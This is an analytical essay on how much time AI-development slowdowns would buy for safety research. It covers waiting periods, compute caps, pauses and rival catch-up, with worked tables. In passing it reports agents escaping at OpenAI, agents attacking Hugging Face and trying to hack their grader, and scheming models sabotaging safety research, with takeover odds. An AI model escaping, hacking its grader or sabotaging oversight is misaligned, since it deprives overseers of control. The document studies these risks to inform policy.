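Some research can't be sped up. If a team needs a month of ordinary use to see how a model's behaviour changes over time, it can make 12 observations in 12 months and 15 in 15. A three-month delay adds 25%, regardless of the stage. This is less than the 55% in the worked example but more than the 17% in a world without agents. Agents have cut the time before the danger level from 18 months to 12 without speeding up these observations, so each month is a larger share of the total.

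The delay also adds 25% to the number of results that people can check by hand.

Percentages are misleading when each step depends on the one before. *A note about differential technological development* gives an extreme example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can also run in parallel, but each takes 25 years no matter how many people are available. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it comes two years sooner, the research won't be finished in time, even if faster AI progress helped people complete the other 900 person-years.

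The value of a short delay depends on how many experiments researchers still have to run in sequence, which nobody knows. Suppose each experiment takes three months and depends on the result of the last, and researchers have 12 months without a delay. If they need four experiments, they will finish anyway. If they need five, they will finish only with a three-month delay. If they need seven, three extra months won't be enough.

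The note's argument is strongest for theory, where researchers may have to find the right concepts before they can divide up the work. It accepts that many people can study the behaviour of existing models at the same time. One commenter objects that engineering is much easier to split up than mathematics, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. The reply is that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Both could be right about different parts of the field. Reducing a known failure, as Anthropic's agents did for ten failures, looks much more like engineering than working out what would count as evidence that a model isn't scheming.

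Agents can shorten a chain of steps if the time goes into thinking. An agent that thinks five times as fast as a person, and works around the clock instead of eight hours a day, gets through 15 months of one person's working time in a month. But it would need to be good enough to do the thinking, and so far agents have done badly at open-ended research. It would also have to wait for the training runs and observations between steps.

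### Which research speeds up first

In the worked example, safety research and capability research speed up together. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes two worlds in which one speeds up before the other. In World 1, AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030 and alignment research ten times as fast in 2032. In World 2, safety research speeds up in 2030 and capability research in 2032, after researchers have solved key safety problems. The dates are illustrative.

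Safety researchers do 100 times as much work per step in capability in World 2 as in World 1. Suppose a step used to take a year. In World 1, developers now complete it in 1.2 months, and safety researchers, still working at their old pace, do 1.2 units of work in that time. In World 2, the step still takes a year, and safety researchers do 120 units.

A three-month delay adds 30 units in World 2, which is 25% more. In World 1 it adds only 3 units, but that raises the total from 1.2 to 4.2, which is three and a half times as much. This is still much less than the 12 units researchers would have done without AI.

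To judge which world is more likely, the forecast scores five areas of safety research and five of capability research on how easily AI could speed them up. Capability research averages 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21. But interpretability, at 5.53, scores slightly higher than improving pretraining algorithms, at 5.37. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

The scores combine seven factors, and the two weighted most heavily nearly cancel out. Capability researchers get much clearer feedback on whether they have succeeded (7.5 on average, against 3.4 for safety). But a shortage of chips holds them back more, so extra labour helps them less (4.5 against 8.1). Most of the remaining gap comes from lower-weighted factors: safety research needs more original insight, companies have less financial reason to automate it, and a scheming AI might sabotage it.

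The forecast took about a week, and its ratings average one person's judgements with those of three chatbots, so the exact scores mean little. But its conclusion is fairly robust. Removing the risk of sabotage doesn't change it, and the weight on the chip shortage would have to more than double for safety research to come out ahead.

A commenter suggests that capability research might slow down later because its tests could take longer. To find out whether a change has improved an agent that works on its own for months, developers may have to let it work for months, unless they find a quicker test that predicts the result. Capability research would then depend on calendar time too, while many safety experiments can use much shorter tasks, so the order might be closer to World 2.

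If the world resembles World 1, the value of a delay depends on why safety research is behind. It may need more capable models, for instance because current ones lack the judgement to choose what to measure. In that case, a delay also postpones the speed-up in safety research. But researchers may be short of good benchmarks, detailed research proposals and software that agents can use, all of which people can build with current models. A delay then gives safety research time to catch up, and the research continues to benefit after the delay ends.

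The evidence so far suggests that more benchmarks would help right away, because coding agents do well once they have them, but making good benchmarks still takes people's time.

The forecast also suggests a one-month waiting period in which safety researchers would already use each new model. In the worked example, an extra month with third-stage agents would add 6 units, or 18%. The real gain would be smaller because capability research would continue during the wait.

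## How many months the proposed measures would gain

A company that stops all capability research for 90 days delays its later models by about 90 days, or by less if it catches up afterwards. Most of the measures under discussion stop only part of the work, so their length is a poor guide to the delay they cause. By Lifland's estimates, a 14-day waiting period could delay the automation of most office work by four weeks, because it applies to each new model in turn. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because nearly all other work continues.

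These estimates come from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which usually measures delay to two milestones. The first is the full automation of AI research, which Lifland and colleagues define as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the group's simulation to estimate the delay to superintelligence as well:

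| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

The last column fits the others well, but it comes from the same simulation, so it isn't independent support.

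### The simulation behind the estimates

In the AI Futures Model, AI systems gradually take over coding and get better at choosing experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. This speeds up research, which improves the systems further. The group runs the simulation with many combinations of plausible inputs. The results vary widely, and the first two columns of the table give their medians.

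The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In August, its most aggressive forecaster put the chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 at 50%. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, and they put the chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure for the current acceleration, the median date for fully automated AI research was February 2027. They have several ideas about why the simulation was wrong before, but no firm conclusion.

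A wrong date doesn't necessarily make the estimated delay wrong, since the same error affects the simulation with and without the measure. How much AI speeds up research matters more. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which one part of research taste improves only a sixth as fast as in the original. That part is judging whether a good test result reflects something valuable, and it improves more slowly because such judgements are hard to check. This change moved the automation of white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is four times the longest delay Lifland expects from a 90-day wait. If new models speed up research less than the group assumes, a waiting period also gains less time, because the older model that researchers have to keep using is nearly as good as the new one.

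### How a waiting period adds up

Suppose each new model takes four units of research to develop. Researchers do one unit a month with today's model, and each new model doubles their speed. During a two-month waiting period, they have to continue with the best model that has already completed its wait:

| New model | Months to develop without a wait | Months with a two-month wait | Total delay so far |
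|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 0.25 | 1 | 3.25 |

The first wait delays research by one month instead of two, because researchers still work at half the speed the new model would allow. By the time they develop the fifth model, they are using one that is two generations old, and the work takes four times as long as it would without the rule. The delay therefore grows as AI progress accelerates, which is why Lifland's estimates are larger for the second milestone than for the first. If each model made research only 10% faster instead of twice as fast, the delay from the first wait would be less than six days.

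Häggström made a simpler calculation for Anthropic's 14-day wait. If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point of no return, and nothing improves during the waits, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström meant this as an optimistic figure, and the simulation gives less than half as many days.

Lifland's figures for the 60- to 90-day wait are also somewhat generous. They are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei would apply the rule only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up.

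Anthropic's waiting period lets safety researchers use a new model immediately. Under annawang's stricter version, a company could use the new model only for safety testing for at least the first 10 days, and possibly up to 90 later on. Researchers could check whether it lies about fixing bugs, but they apparently couldn't have it write the code for an interpretability study of another model. The stricter rule would be easier to enforce, but safety researchers would lose some of the help that makes a late month of delay valuable.

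### Keeping capability researchers on older models

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, includes a much longer version of the same measure. Companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. In December 2026, they could use only models finished by early March. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled between March and October, so the rule would have an effect from its first day.

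Most of the effect would still come later, because the faster models improve, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind. The group points out that people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should therefore expect to give up little by accepting the rule. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model has both the ability and the opportunity to sabotage AI research.

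The group would ideally let safety researchers and the people who test and monitor newer models use those models. But it would drop these exceptions if companies exploited them, for example by labelling capability research as safety research. Safety teams would then have to work with nine-month-old agents too, although they would have more time.

### Why postponing one training run gains so little

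Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment first. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later as a result, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both can be true because a company can lose a good part of its lead without much changing when those capabilities arrive.

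During the six weeks, capability researchers can still run experiments, prepare data and train existing models further, and the delayed pretraining run benefits from anything they learn. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms made computing power about 3.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late is about 16% more efficient.

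The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made capability research, say, 7% faster, work that would have taken 39 days takes 42. A 14-day waiting period gains more time because it also applies to later models, which might make research several times faster.

Safety researchers can keep using every existing model during the postponement, but they have to wait six weeks longer to study the next one.

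### Limits on computing power for capability research

Another of the August proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. In its simulation, the AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as putting another 5% of computing power into capability research would.

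Publication means auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research, which is difficult because a lot of research improves both safety and capabilities. A company that used this share for capability research would pay for it alone and give the results to all its competitors. However, a company might keep its best training code and model designs out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its frontier models. The group would start with a 5% minimum and let auditors approve exceptions.

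A company could also get around the minimum for customers by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and then buying that data. The group would therefore prohibit companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler cap that would limit capability research to 15% of a company's computing power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of rapid progress driven by automated AI research, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

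In Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap, capability research gets 64% of the computing power. Cutting this to 15% would leave capability researchers with less than a quarter of what they had. By Greenblatt's equation, having less computing power for experiments would reduce their speed to about 52% of what it was, and they would slow down further if they could also run fewer agents. If full automation of AI research were otherwise a year away, it would instead be about two years away, so Larsen and Dean's estimate is plausible.

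The cap doesn't restrict safety research, which could use the newest models and would probably get more chips. In the same example, its share of chips rises from 4% to 11% as capability research shrinks. If Gan's formula holds with 4% as the starting point, safety researchers would learn about a third faster, and they would also have more time.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period does more once AI carries out much of the research. Used alone, a cap with a fixed percentage gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak.

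### Pauses, risk limits and a limit on pretraining

The simplest August proposal is a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Taken literally, this would stop most of the companies' own safety experiments too, because companies would have to leave idle any chips that customers didn't need. Outside researchers could still pay to use the models. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some computing power for safety research during a pause, but expects this would make the rule harder to enforce.

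Under the group's preferred long-term measure, the length of the delay would depend on the judgement of independent assessors. They would estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company with good evidence that its models were safe might not have to slow down at all, while one that caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor might have to stop using it. The group worries that companies would put pressure on the assessors.

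Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think it would help to train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, but that other measures would help more. Developers could still improve models after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges, and they could game the measure. Safety researchers could keep using any model within the limit.

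### If computing power grew more slowly

A cap changes how companies divide their chips, but progress would also slow if the total supply grew more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule for this:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power for research and training.

In their model, an agent's time horizon depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the algorithms use it. Developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also takes computing power. Since time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the two rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of time horizons. An increase from 27 hours to 108 takes about 7 months at the current doubling time of 3.6 months, and would take about 14 months at half the growth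 rate.

By the same rule, a one-time cut in computing power eventually causes a delay equal to the time needed to regrow what was lost. If computing power grows 2.8-fold a year, as ronbodkin assumes, a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its chips to 15% needs about 17 months to restore the computing power that research had before, somewhat longer than Larsen and Dean's estimate.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections, in which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. An agent with an 80% chance would be delayed by seven years.

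These long delays depend on the assumption that only computing power limits the search for better algorithms. If so, a company couldn't speed up the search by adding AI researchers without adding chips, so software alone could never drive runaway progress. METR's assessment is evidence against the assumption, because it attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Time horizons also now double about twice as fast as in the paper's data. But if Tadepalli is right that extra computing power for experiments explains much of that acceleration at Anthropic, the rule may still be roughly correct for now. It would become less reliable as AI took over more of the research, which is when a delay of months would matter most to people worried about an intelligence explosion.

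### Hidden work

A company can weaken any of these measures by doing the forbidden work in secret. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this also applies to rules that don't mention computing power. For example, a company could observe a waiting period on the chips that auditors can see while using its new model for capability research on other chips.

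Larsen and Dean would therefore have companies log everything that runs on their chips, sort it into capability research and other uses, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Even without a plan by the company's leaders, staff might classify borderline projects favourably or do some of the work on another company's chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the online version of the proposal, estimates that with additional safeguards the remaining error would be about 6%, even if companies try hard to evade them. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%. By Greenblatt's equation, the additional computing power for experiments would make its progress about 16% faster than the cap is meant to allow.

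### Stored-up progress

Some of the delay can disappear when a measure ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for this: the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and developers can largely return to where they would have been without it. A 15% cap could meet both. The company would keep buying chips to serve customers, and on the day the cap ended it could move them to capability research and test any ideas that had been waiting for a large experiment. In a pause, companies might also generate training data in advance.

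A waiting period lets less unused progress build up, because companies can use each model once its wait is over. annawang chose not to block the training of the next model partly because ideas for better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that ends too early may add no time to the critical period, or even shorten it. It recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate, which would also prevent a sudden jump at the end.

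In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) points out that OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and be no slower overall. A slowdown would then set the company back less, but if its models arrived just as soon, safety researchers would gain no time.

### Rivals who continue

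A measure that binds only some developers gains time only until others reach the same capability. If Anthropic alone adopted a 60-to-90-day wait, a US competitor a few months behind might overtake it, and frontier models would then improve at the competitor's pace. A US law would bind that competitor too, but not Chinese developers. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the lead at about 4 to 8 months.

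The AI Futures Project responds to the objection that China would catch up by arguing that a US slowdown would slow China down too, because much of its progress comes from copying. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and use algorithms discovered in the US. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. If the US lead is six months, Chinese developers would close an average of half a month of it for each month of a pause, so a three-month pause would use up only about a month and a half of the lead. They would probably close it faster at first, while they could still learn from the newest American models.

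On these estimates, a waiting period would delay the US by two to five months and leave it still ahead, but a 15% cap could eliminate its lead. The group thinks the US can gain at most about a year by acting alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Amodei also wants the US to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Theft could end the lead much sooner. Parrack says the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. A slowdown gives them time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could end up with a larger lead by slowing down than by racing.

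Parrack also argues that the lead in months matters less than the lead in chips. The US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might let the US company do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The US could therefore use up its lead in months and still keep pace with China using only a fraction of US chips. This advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and US companies didn't.

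The AI Futures Project likewise expects that the US could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. But US companies would then rush through the last stage before the danger level, when each month of safety research is likely to be most valuable.

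## Whether a delay is worth more now or later

A company with a six-month lead can either use it now to study today's models or save it until its models are close to the danger level. In the worked example, a month with the last stage's agents produced four times as much safety research as a month with today's, which is a good reason to save the lead. But a company that saves its lead might misjudge when to stop, or decide not to stop at all.

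### The argument for saving the lead

In *Against SURA* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander sorts strategies for the arrival of superintelligence into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, ideally for decades. If nobody can get one, Plan C is for the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, spend the time on alignment research, and release what they hope is an aligned superintelligence just before a less careful competitor catches up. Alexander uses SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") to mean the view that a safety-minded company has to stop now whatever its competitors do, and that its employees should quit. He prefers Plan A, but thinks SURA would ruin Plan C while doing little or nothing for Plan A.

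The lead might be six months for one company or two months for a pair of them. Alexander wants them to spend it at the last moment because their research can then use models that are almost superintelligent. Such a model probably resembles a dangerous one more than any earlier model does, so researchers learn more from studying it. It is also the best research assistant they have had. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and defends it only as the best option if nobody can stop the race.

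The AI Futures Project also considers late months the most valuable, partly because smarter AI can help more with alignment and governance, and partly because haste is most dangerous then. In an example from its August proposals, AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Restraint guided by independent risk assessments lowers it to about 40%, which is still very high, without letting China get ahead. These numbers are only illustrative.

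The economics blogger Nicholas Decker gives another reason for keeping a lead. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), Decker argues that companies can afford to pay for heavier monitoring, or for a delay when training takes a worrying turn, only if they are ahead. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years. If that is right, a pause now would use up the lead long before it was most useful.

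### Recognising the last safe moment

Amodei expects trouble sooner. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The world could recover from that, so it falls short of the danger level, but the early end of his range is March 2027. If the danger level follows soon after, a pause that began today would already be late, and there would be little left to debate about when to start one.

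Much smaller disagreements could also spoil Plan C. Suppose a company expects models to become dangerous at a certain time horizon and is wrong by a factor of two. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, its estimate of the last safe date is off by 3.6 months, which is longer than the two-month joint lead in Alexander's example. When progress is faster, the same mistake shifts the date by fewer months, but the lead is probably shorter too.

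Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project compares putting off a slowdown to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover criticises rules that stop a company only when auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. He argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make such an argument compelling for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while the company pressed them to let it continue.

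Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes the ability to track risk from the ability to restrain development. Plan C depends on both working within a few weeks, at the end of a race. A slowdown that starts now requires much less precise risk tracking, because nobody has to identify the last safe moment.

### Whether the company would stop, and whether it could use its models

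Westover points out that a company's promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous is hard to believe. Pausing now, despite the real sacrifice, shows that the company is serious. If the promise has no date, the pause could also take others by surprise and leave too little time for an international agreement.

The companies' behaviour since September gives some reason for doubt. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, notes that they released several stronger models within weeks of endorsing a slower pace. This is weak evidence, because they had presumably done most of the work on those models beforehand. OpenAI had paused its training in July after its agents escaped, and Anthropic has since postponed a training run. But both interruptions were short, and neither came when Plan C requires a stop, with superintelligence and its profits within reach.

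A company that stops in time may still be unable to use its best models for alignment research, because the most capable models are also the most able to sabotage it without anyone noticing. If the company uses an older model that it understands better, it loses some of the research speedup it waited for.

If a late month is worth four early ones, saving the lead is better than using it early only if the company has more than a 25% chance of using it as planned. If the agents it can trust are only twice as productive as today's, that chance has to be above 50%. Suppose the company has a 60% chance of recognising the moment, a 60% chance of actually stopping and a 60% chance of having agents it can trust. If these are independent, the chance that everything works is 22%, which is below both thresholds. The 60% figures are invented to illustrate how a plan can be fairly likely to succeed at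 every step and still be worse than starting early.

### What it costs to build a lead

Plan C works better the further ahead the safety-minded companies are, so they have a reason to race until the moment they stop. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to this in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He thinks the plan amounts to the cruder view that America should build powerful AI first because Americans are the good guys. He would rather people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly by that standard, since any company that trusts its own motives could use it to justify racing.

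Racing also leaves less time for research. Suppose a company reaches the danger level three months sooner to gain one more month of lead at that point. If that month is worth four early months, the company gains the equivalent of four early months and loses three. But if a competitor speeds up in response and cancels the extra lead, the company loses three months of research and gains nothing.

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts more of Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He agrees that Plan A probably won't happen and that a large share of the good outcomes come from Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the plans, because convincing companies that alignment matters, educating politicians and developing technology to verify a treaty all help with both, though not equally. He is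 unsure whether alignment would succeed under Plan C, and thinks anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason.

His reply weakens one part of the argument for waiting, the idea that public pressure for a slowdown now would leave companies less able to use their lead well later. It doesn't show that a month of delay now is worth as much as a month later.

### The argument for slowing down at once

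Lifland is also in the group that considers late months the most valuable, yet wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. These views are compatible because Lifland doesn't treat the total delay as fixed. In Lifland's plan, the US would pause to buy time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The US would resume only if that failed and China's leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Using up a few months of the US lead hardly matters if the early pause leads to years of agreed slowdown, but if the talks fail, the US has used time that would have been worth more later.

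In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a leading company stop capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if the pause doesn't lead others to pause too. He argues that Alexander attacked a weaker version, in which a company stops for good and dismisses its researchers.

Whether such a trial is worthwhile depends on the chance that others join. In this example, one unit is a month of safety research with today's agents. If the company pauses for two months and nobody follows, it gains 2 units but loses two months of lead, worth 8 units at the end. If the others follow and the pause lasts a year, it gains 12 units. The trial breaks even when the chance of others joining is one in three. The required chance would be lower if the company doubted that it would use its lead as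 planned, or if its competitors had been copying its work and so slowed down too.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to some of his critics. Alexander accepts that safety-minded companies may fail to agree on a pause. He compares demanding that one of them stop alone to demanding that Ukraine surrender unilaterally because war is evil. Pace prefers to compare the company to a militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and then to restore democracy. Alexander's comparison assumes that competitors would continue regardless. Irving's trial would test that assumption, but the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were really pausing, and Irving says companies tend not to act on such evidence.

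Poor security is another reason to slow down early. The AI Futures Project concedes that if companies can't prevent theft or copying, more time with weaker models may be better, because competitors then have less to take. Westover mentions an opposing argument that companies could continue until their models help secure their systems, then pause. The timing of the pause would then depend on one ability that people can test, which seems more practical than waiting for a certain level of danger.

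### Whether researchers would be stuck with weak models

In 2023, the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers improve a model by noticing a mistake, choosing a correction and checking whether it worked. During a pause, they could have done this only with GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought they could already align pretty well. Belrose thought a pause would return alignment research to its conditions before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. In Belrose's view, the theories they produced then did little to help and were sometimes misleading.

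Amodei agrees that slowing down in 2023 would have taught researchers little about alignment, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things nobody could have studied in GPT-4, such as going after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the success of the group and trying to hack the system that graded them.

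This answers much of Belrose's objection, because there are now plenty of mistakes to correct, and researchers could keep testing corrections throughout a pause. But the same reasoning might seem to favour putting off a pause again, because if models were too weak in 2023 and are useful now, those of late 2027 should be more useful still.

Having stronger models to study wouldn't necessarily make a later delay worth more. Since 2023, models have begun to show the kinds of failure researchers worry about. A stronger model will show new ones, but these are of limited use to researchers who haven't explained the old ones. If each new model shows five new kinds of failure and researchers can explain three before the next model arrives, the number left unexplained grows by two each time. Another model would help only if its failures were more informative than those already known.

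Amodei's answer does imply waiting to slow down when models are considered as research assistants. Agents keep getting better, and today's agents still do badly at open-ended research. The case for waiting is therefore stronger if alignment research mainly lacks good help than if it mainly lacks time to study what models already do.

Part of Belrose's objection also still holds, because nobody can study failures that haven't appeared yet. By 2028, the models of 2026 may seem primitive too.

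### How catching up can shorten the late period

A pause now could leave researchers with less time near the danger level. Belrose expected better hardware to build up during a pause, which developers could use all at once when it ended. The price-performance of chips had been doubling about every 2.5 years, so it would improve 16-fold over a ten-year pause, but only by about 15% over six months.

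The new chips and untested ideas that companies store up matter more for a short pause. The AI Futures Project notes that companies could also keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

Suppose models would reach the danger level in nine months without a pause: six months with agents like today's, then three with agents that make a month of safety research worth four times as much. During a six-month pause, companies' computing power keeps growing at the 2.8-fold annual rate mentioned earlier. If capability research speeds up with computing power as in Greenblatt's equation, the remaining nine months shrink to about seven and a half. If untested ideas and more efficient software also help, the effect could be larger. The last column assumes that everything goes twice as fast after the pause:

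| | No pause | Pause, no catching up | Pause, more chips | Pause, twice as fast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months paused | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Months in the early period | 6 | 6 | 4.9 | 3 |
| Months in the late period | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total months | 9 | 15 | 13.4 | 10.5 |
| Safety research, in months at today's rate | 18 | 24 | 20.9 | 15 |

If companies speed up after the pause only because they have more chips, the pause still adds 16% to total safety research. It would do harm only if late months were worth at least about ten times as much as early ones. But if companies can go twice as fast afterwards, the pause reduces total safety research by a sixth, even though AI reaches the danger level a month and a half later.

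Some people instead fear that progress wouldn't recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues that AI has been improving quickly because investment keeps growing, and that investors would be hard to win back once a pause interrupted that growth. A pause would then probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little money for AI. This would help safety research by making the late period longer, but wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

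Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, considers this worry exaggerated. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace writes that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it's really so valuable, and that failing to stop dangerous AI soon would be far worse than stopping it too much. That seems right for a pause of several months, during which companies could keep selling access to their existing models, but it is less obvious for a pause of decades.

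### Rules that preserve the late months

Companies catch up most easily when a rule stops their work completely and then ends on a known date. Leicht prefers to flatten the curve of AI progress, letting companies go faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience and slowing them when institutions can't cope. Companies have less reason to store up work under this approach because the restrictions don't all end on a fixed date.

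In one of Larsen and Dean's examples of a compute cap, the share of a company's computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so new chips go mostly to customers while the cap lasts. But the company could still catch up if the cap ended suddenly, and a constant cap does less in the later months than in the early ones.

Limits on which models can assist capability research, such as the nine-month lag from the AI Futures Project, have more effect in the late period. Westover's suggestions include a fixed cutoff that would ban models made after January 2026 from AI research. The permitted models would fall further behind the best ones with every new release. The ban would need to end gradually, because otherwise researchers could jump to the newest model overnight.

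A government or group of companies could therefore set a moderate compute cap now and add a waiting period that grows longer as models approach the danger level. This would give researchers some time with today's models and wouldn't depend on companies stopping at the right moment. But it would slow progress less in the coming months than the immediate pause Lifland wants, and it would work only if the rules were still in force when models neared the danger level.

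### What each side would have to show

People who want to wait would have to show that better assistants help as much as they assume. To test this, a company could give the same open-ended alignment projects to its newest model and to one from six months earlier, with equal computing power and human help. Researchers who didn't know which model produced the results would grade them. If the newer model produced twice as much usable research, a fourfold gain from a much later model would be believable. If it only ran more experiments of the same quality, the main reason for saving the lead would be much weaker.

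They would also have to show that companies can predict important changes. A company could publish forecasts of when its models will acquire particular abilities, and those forecasts would have to be off by much less time than the length of its lead. Forecasters don't have a good record. METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised even the most aggressive forecaster at the AI Futures Project.

People who want to slow down now would have to show that what researchers learn from today's models remains useful for later ones. They could test this by applying fixes developed for an early 2026 model, unchanged, to its successors. When Anthropic tried its agents' methods on other models, the results were mixed. If most fixes stop working within a model or two, another six months with today's models adds little.

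It would also help to know why serious failures remain unexplained. Companies could pick a few from their own records and give some teams three extra months to work on them with the same agents. If those teams usually found the cause, they had lacked time, which an immediate slowdown would provide. If they were still stuck, they may need better models.

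## What researchers would do with extra time, and what past delays were used for

How much a slowdown helps safety research depends on how companies use their staff and chips during the extra months. A company that postpones a training run but leaves everyone at their old jobs won't do much more safety research. Proponents of a slowdown have suggested many uses for the time. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their own work in 2026, which provides a little evidence about how companies use a delay.

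### What proponents want the time for

In the "Why Pace?" section of his September essay, Amodei writes that the question about slowing down was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He names four areas that would benefit, which Brittney Ball (2026) summarises in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. One is operational excellence, which means monitoring agents, keeping them inside their test environments, and correcting faults in training tasks and data. The others are alignment, interpretability, and a wider range of tests, which matters because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding problems.

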